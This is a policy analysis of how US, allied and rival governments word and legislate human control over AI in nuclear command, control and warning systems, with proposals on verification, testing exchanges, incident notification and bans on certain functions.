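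Warning software was discarding detections and raising alerts on its own long before 2022. If the US pledge required a person to act at each of these steps, the United States would have broken it on the day it published the pledge. The review does not define "critical", "informing" or "in the loop", but officials must have a looser reading in mind, perhaps that a person has to confirm a warning before it reaches the president. Under that reading, a filter could hide tracks from a crew as long as the crew confirmed the warnings that remained.

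Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official and an early supporter of the pledge, told ChinaTalk that he wanted only to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. He suggested a commitment on AI and nuclear decisions in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended restrictions that year. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and McGuire thinks it got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. He expects AI to be a great help in early warning and calls it "profoundly wrong" to turn his aim into a ban on AI throughout NC3. His account is one participant's memory, but it gives some reason to doubt that the drafters chose "informing" to restrict warning software.

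The sentence also mentions only decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, although a war could involve many decisions in between. McGuire expects leaders to delegate some of these, possibly to AI. In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi imagined a president approving a whole strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would attack their targets without separate approval. He said no American nuclear delivery system can do this today. The pledge would require a person in the loop if each attack counted as part of executing the president's decision, but it might not apply if each attack counted as a new decision.

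### From "informing" to "advising"

Strategic Command changed the wording in its 2026 statement to Congress, promising that AI will not replace human decision-making "critical to advising and executing" the president's decisions.

Advising is usually narrower than informing. A general who recommends an option is advising the president, whereas a radar operator who confirms a track is only providing information. If a model merged satellite and radar data into an attack assessment that no person checked, this would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 wording. It might be acceptable under the 2026 wording as long as officers still decided what to recommend.

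The 2025 statement also covered "all actions", while the new one covers "human decision-making". Dropping a track from a display is an action, but few people would call it a decision, so the new wording may not cover it. The new wording could be stricter in another respect, because a critic could argue that AI has replaced the decision-making of an officer who approves every result without thinking, even though that officer is still in the loop.

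The change in wording may not reflect a change in policy. Strategic Command had a new commander, officials rewrite these statements every year, and the drafters may have treated the two words as synonyms. A statement to Congress also does not necessarily change the policy it describes. A new directive, or a commander's explanation that the old pledge no longer covers warning, would be stronger evidence of a retreat, but neither appears to be public. A senator could probably clarify this by asking whether the 2022 sentence still applies to attack assessment.

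None of this wording shows what the command has installed. Cotton told the subcommittee that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that much of the adoption was still to come. The only project he named in that part of his statement was a pilot to monitor NC3 cybersecurity.

### What Congress has passed

Congress adopted its own policy in December 2024, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual defence policy law. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that creates no legal duty. This opinion lists ways AI could help, including making early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

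Under the policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions three safeguards: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. All three concern the weapons or the order to use them, not whether the warning that prompted the order is true.

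The section uses "should not" where a prohibition would normally use "shall not", and it contains no penalty or reporting requirement. The law refers to human action "in execution of" decisions, which is narrower than the summary in the database that hosts this copy, where the policy is described as protecting human decision-making.

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of its nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, covers missile numbers, new weapons and reports on the B-21 bomber, but not AI. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and the ones they analyse in detail are not specific to nuclear command. A new ban on AI in nuclear command would probably have attracted attention, although an overview can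 miss a minor clause.

Two general provisions of the act could still affect nuclear systems. One requires a Pentagon committee to report by 31 January 2027 on a strategy for advanced AI, including ways to maintain appropriate human decision-making. The other requires the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

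A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A specialised tool for missile warning crews could easily have fewer users and so be exempt from the compulsory assessment. Basumallik and colleagues similarly write that some of the most powerful military AI systems may be available to only a few people.

### The bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger text on 10 June 2026. Its draft of the 2027 act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023.

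The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. Under the committee's draft ban, software could still choose and rank targets as long as it did not decide to launch. The draft also would not cover a missile-track filter or an attack assessment model.

Other parts of the draft could make analysis easier to check. Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to provide operators with adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee says these rules would cover "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", but whether that includes missile warning software may depend on the definitions in the final act.

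The government would also need enough people to enforce them. The draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's independent test office, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The bill is not yet law. Senators withdrew a motion to begin debating it on 23 July 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes work on a version that both chambers could accept. Lawmakers could change or remove the nuclear ban before a final vote.

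### Britain, France and China

In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording covers every decision about using the weapons, so it avoids the gap between starting and ending nuclear use. However, it has the same problem with "informing" as the American sentence.

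Britain had already published a narrower promise that June, in its policy on military AI. It said it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The phrase makes clear that elected leaders should be in charge, but does not specify who or what should prepare the information they receive.

In November 2024, after a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, China and the United States jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers one of the ten functions in the previous section. According to Vaddi, the United States had worked for a couple of years to obtain something like its own 2022 pledge, but the result was much simpler and less expansive. He would not call it an agreement, since each government had put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting.

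The statement was still an achievement. McGuire notes that China is rarely willing to make any commitment on nuclear policy, and Scharre and Depp called the statement "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks. But China could fully automate its attack assessment without breaking it, and this statement alone wouldn't prevent the United States from doing the same. The two countries announced a new dialogue on AI in September 2026 and could use it to discuss the earlier steps.

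### The other nuclear-armed states

Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not mention AI. Russia does not appear to have published a pledge like the American one. Saltini found in 2023 that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, emphasised human oversight and accepted the idea of a human in the loop, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Her findings draw on confidential talks with experts from the five countries, so they are evidence of how specialists think but do not commit any government.

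A Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, shows how much the interpretation of a pledge matters. By the usual account, it was designed for use if an attack had killed or cut off the leadership. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it had lost contact with the high command. Duty officers in a protected bunker could then send the launch order. If this account is right, people remained involved in executing the order, but machines supplied much of their information. Perimeter would comply with a pledge that a person must act before any launch, but probably not with a strict reading of the American pledge.

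India's 2003 doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation. Pakistan gives control of its nuclear weapons to a National Command Authority led by the prime minister. These rules set out who can order a strike and by implication exclude machines, but they do not cover the use of AI in warning or planning.

By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow orders issued in advance, without a computer making the decision. The law still shows that a government may value a guaranteed response over a person's judgment in the moment, especially if it fears that its leader will be killed.

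In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised to keep human control and was not rejecting it by voting no, since a government can support the principle but object to other states setting rules for its nuclear forces.

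The table shows which functions each text covers on a plain reading.

| Text | Warning and assessment | Options and advice | Decision to use the weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review of 2022, repeated in 2025 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
| US, British and French paper of 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
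| British policy of 2022 | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| US-China statement of 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| Strategic Command's statement of 2026 | Unclear | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
| Senate draft for 2027, not yet law | No | No | Yes | Only a decision to launch or detonate |

### Why a promise about analysis is harder to verify

Other governments would struggle to verify any of these promises, but those about launch authority would be easier to check because they concern a clear event and relatively few places. A government could invite visitors to a launch centre, explain which codes its officers need and let the visitors watch two people act together in an exercise. This would not prove that no automatic launch route existed, but such a route would have to connect to the weapons somewhere, and most governments would have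 little reason to build one.

Analysis takes place in far more systems. American NC3 alone has roughly 250. Inspectors who examined 25 of these at random, and could recognise any forbidden software they found, would have a 10% chance of finding it if it were in one system and about a 41% chance if it were in five. They would also need a complete list of the systems used for analysis, and a list of NC3 systems might leave out general intelligence tools that influence what a president hears.

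It is also harder to say what would break a promise of human control over analysis, because a person's part in analysis is a matter of degree, while a launch either requires a person to act or does not. One officer may spend three minutes comparing radar and satellite data before confirming a warning, while another may confirm it after two seconds. Both are in the loop, and inspectors reading a log might find only the difference in time.

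Proof that people check the software properly would itself be sensitive. Suppose a government tested its crews with 200 planted errors and they caught 150. Publishing the result would show that the crews were really checking, but an enemy would also learn that one deception in four might succeed. Details of the software's training data or threshold could be even more useful to an enemy looking for a missile that the software would miss.

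Software is also easy to change. An inspector could confirm that a program exactly matched an approved copy, but the owner could replace it after the visit. Nuclear arms treaties have mostly limited things that the other side can count, such as silos, submarines and bombers. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it can't observe the software used to analyse its images.

An unverified pledge can still have some effect at home, because officers can cite it when they object to a new system and legislators can ask how the system complies. Members of Congress who oversee the armed forces can receive classified briefings that no foreign inspector would get. National oversight of AI in analysis is therefore likely to be stronger than international verification, at least in countries where legislators can challenge the armed forces.

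### Shared definitions and testing methods

The easiest proposal to carry out is for governments to agree on what they mean by human control. For each function, they could state whether a person must act, can intervene or only receives the result.

Two governments could sign the same promise of human control over attack assessment without realising that they disagree about what it means. One might send a warning to the leadership only if an officer approves it, while the other might send it unless an officer cancels it.

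A shared definition would not limit what anyone could build, and negotiators might agree on words vague enough to cover both sides' systems. But even if they failed to agree, each side would learn where the other allowed automation. Saltini suggests that officials discuss how to keep human control, while experts meeting unofficially work on practical ways to assure it. This division makes sense because experts can explore technical ideas without committing their governments.

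Governments could also exchange testing methods without revealing results. They could say whether an independent team checks the software, whether tests include the crews who will use it, and how they look for errors that affect several sensors. The US Air Force already publishes its safety rules for nuclear weapons software, so a government can describe demanding tests without listing the weaknesses found.

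Each side benefits when the other tests its software well, because a false alarm in Moscow could kill Americans. The objection is that better testing also makes a rival's forces more effective. This concern is much greater for software that finds mobile launchers than for software that rejects false missile tracks, so an exchange on testing could begin with early-warning software and leave out software that searches for launchers.

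### Notification of incidents

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a direct precedent for incident notification. Each country promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, in cases that could create a risk of nuclear war. Governments could extend the same idea to serious software faults.

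A notice could prevent one country's mistake from causing another's. During the 1979 false alarm, Soviet officers who noticed American forces going on alert could not have known that a training scenario was the cause. A message explaining the error might have helped if they had believed it.

Trust is the main difficulty. A government preparing an attack could blame its unusual activity on a computer fault, so the recipient would still need to check its own sensors. Governments may also hesitate to admit that their warning systems have failed. They could begin with delayed reports on faults they have already fixed, which would be less useful in a crisis but would help others avoid the same mistakes. The record of failures and near misses in the Senate draft could supply such cases, if the final act keeps it and covers warning software.

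Notices also have to reach the right people. Norway announced its research rocket in 1995, but the radar operators apparently never received the message. Governments would need to regularly test the whole route a notice takes, from the centre that detects a fault to the foreign crew that might misread its effects.

### A ban on certain functions

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would require little change from most governments, because they already say that people will make this decision. The ban would be useful because it would make it harder for a later government to change course. McGuire would go slightly further and rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because he thinks their strategic benefit might be small enough to give up.

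A ban on AI in targeting would affect more of the process but would be harder to define. Planners already use software to match weapons to targets. A law would have to distinguish a program that calculates whether a missile can reach a bunker from one that recommends attacking it. It could allow calculations that planners can check and prohibit programs from selecting or ranking targets. This would slow planners somewhat, which would matter most if a president asked for a new option during an attack.

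Saltini's proposed moratorium on high-risk models would restrict types of model rather than functions. It would cover warning and advice as well as launch decisions, but would still allow simpler classifiers. States would have to agree on how to score each model's risk, which depends heavily on its use. A language model translating old newspapers is much less dangerous than the same model summarising an attack for a president.

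An international ban on AI in analysis would currently depend almost entirely on trust. A government that complied might fear that a rival was secretly using AI to get faster or more accurate warning, and could not easily check. National rules are a better place to start. A legislature could require that crews keep access to the separate sensor data, that software store every track it rejects, and that an independent team inspect the records. These rules would protect a government from its own false alarms, so it would have reason to adopt them even if its rivals did not.
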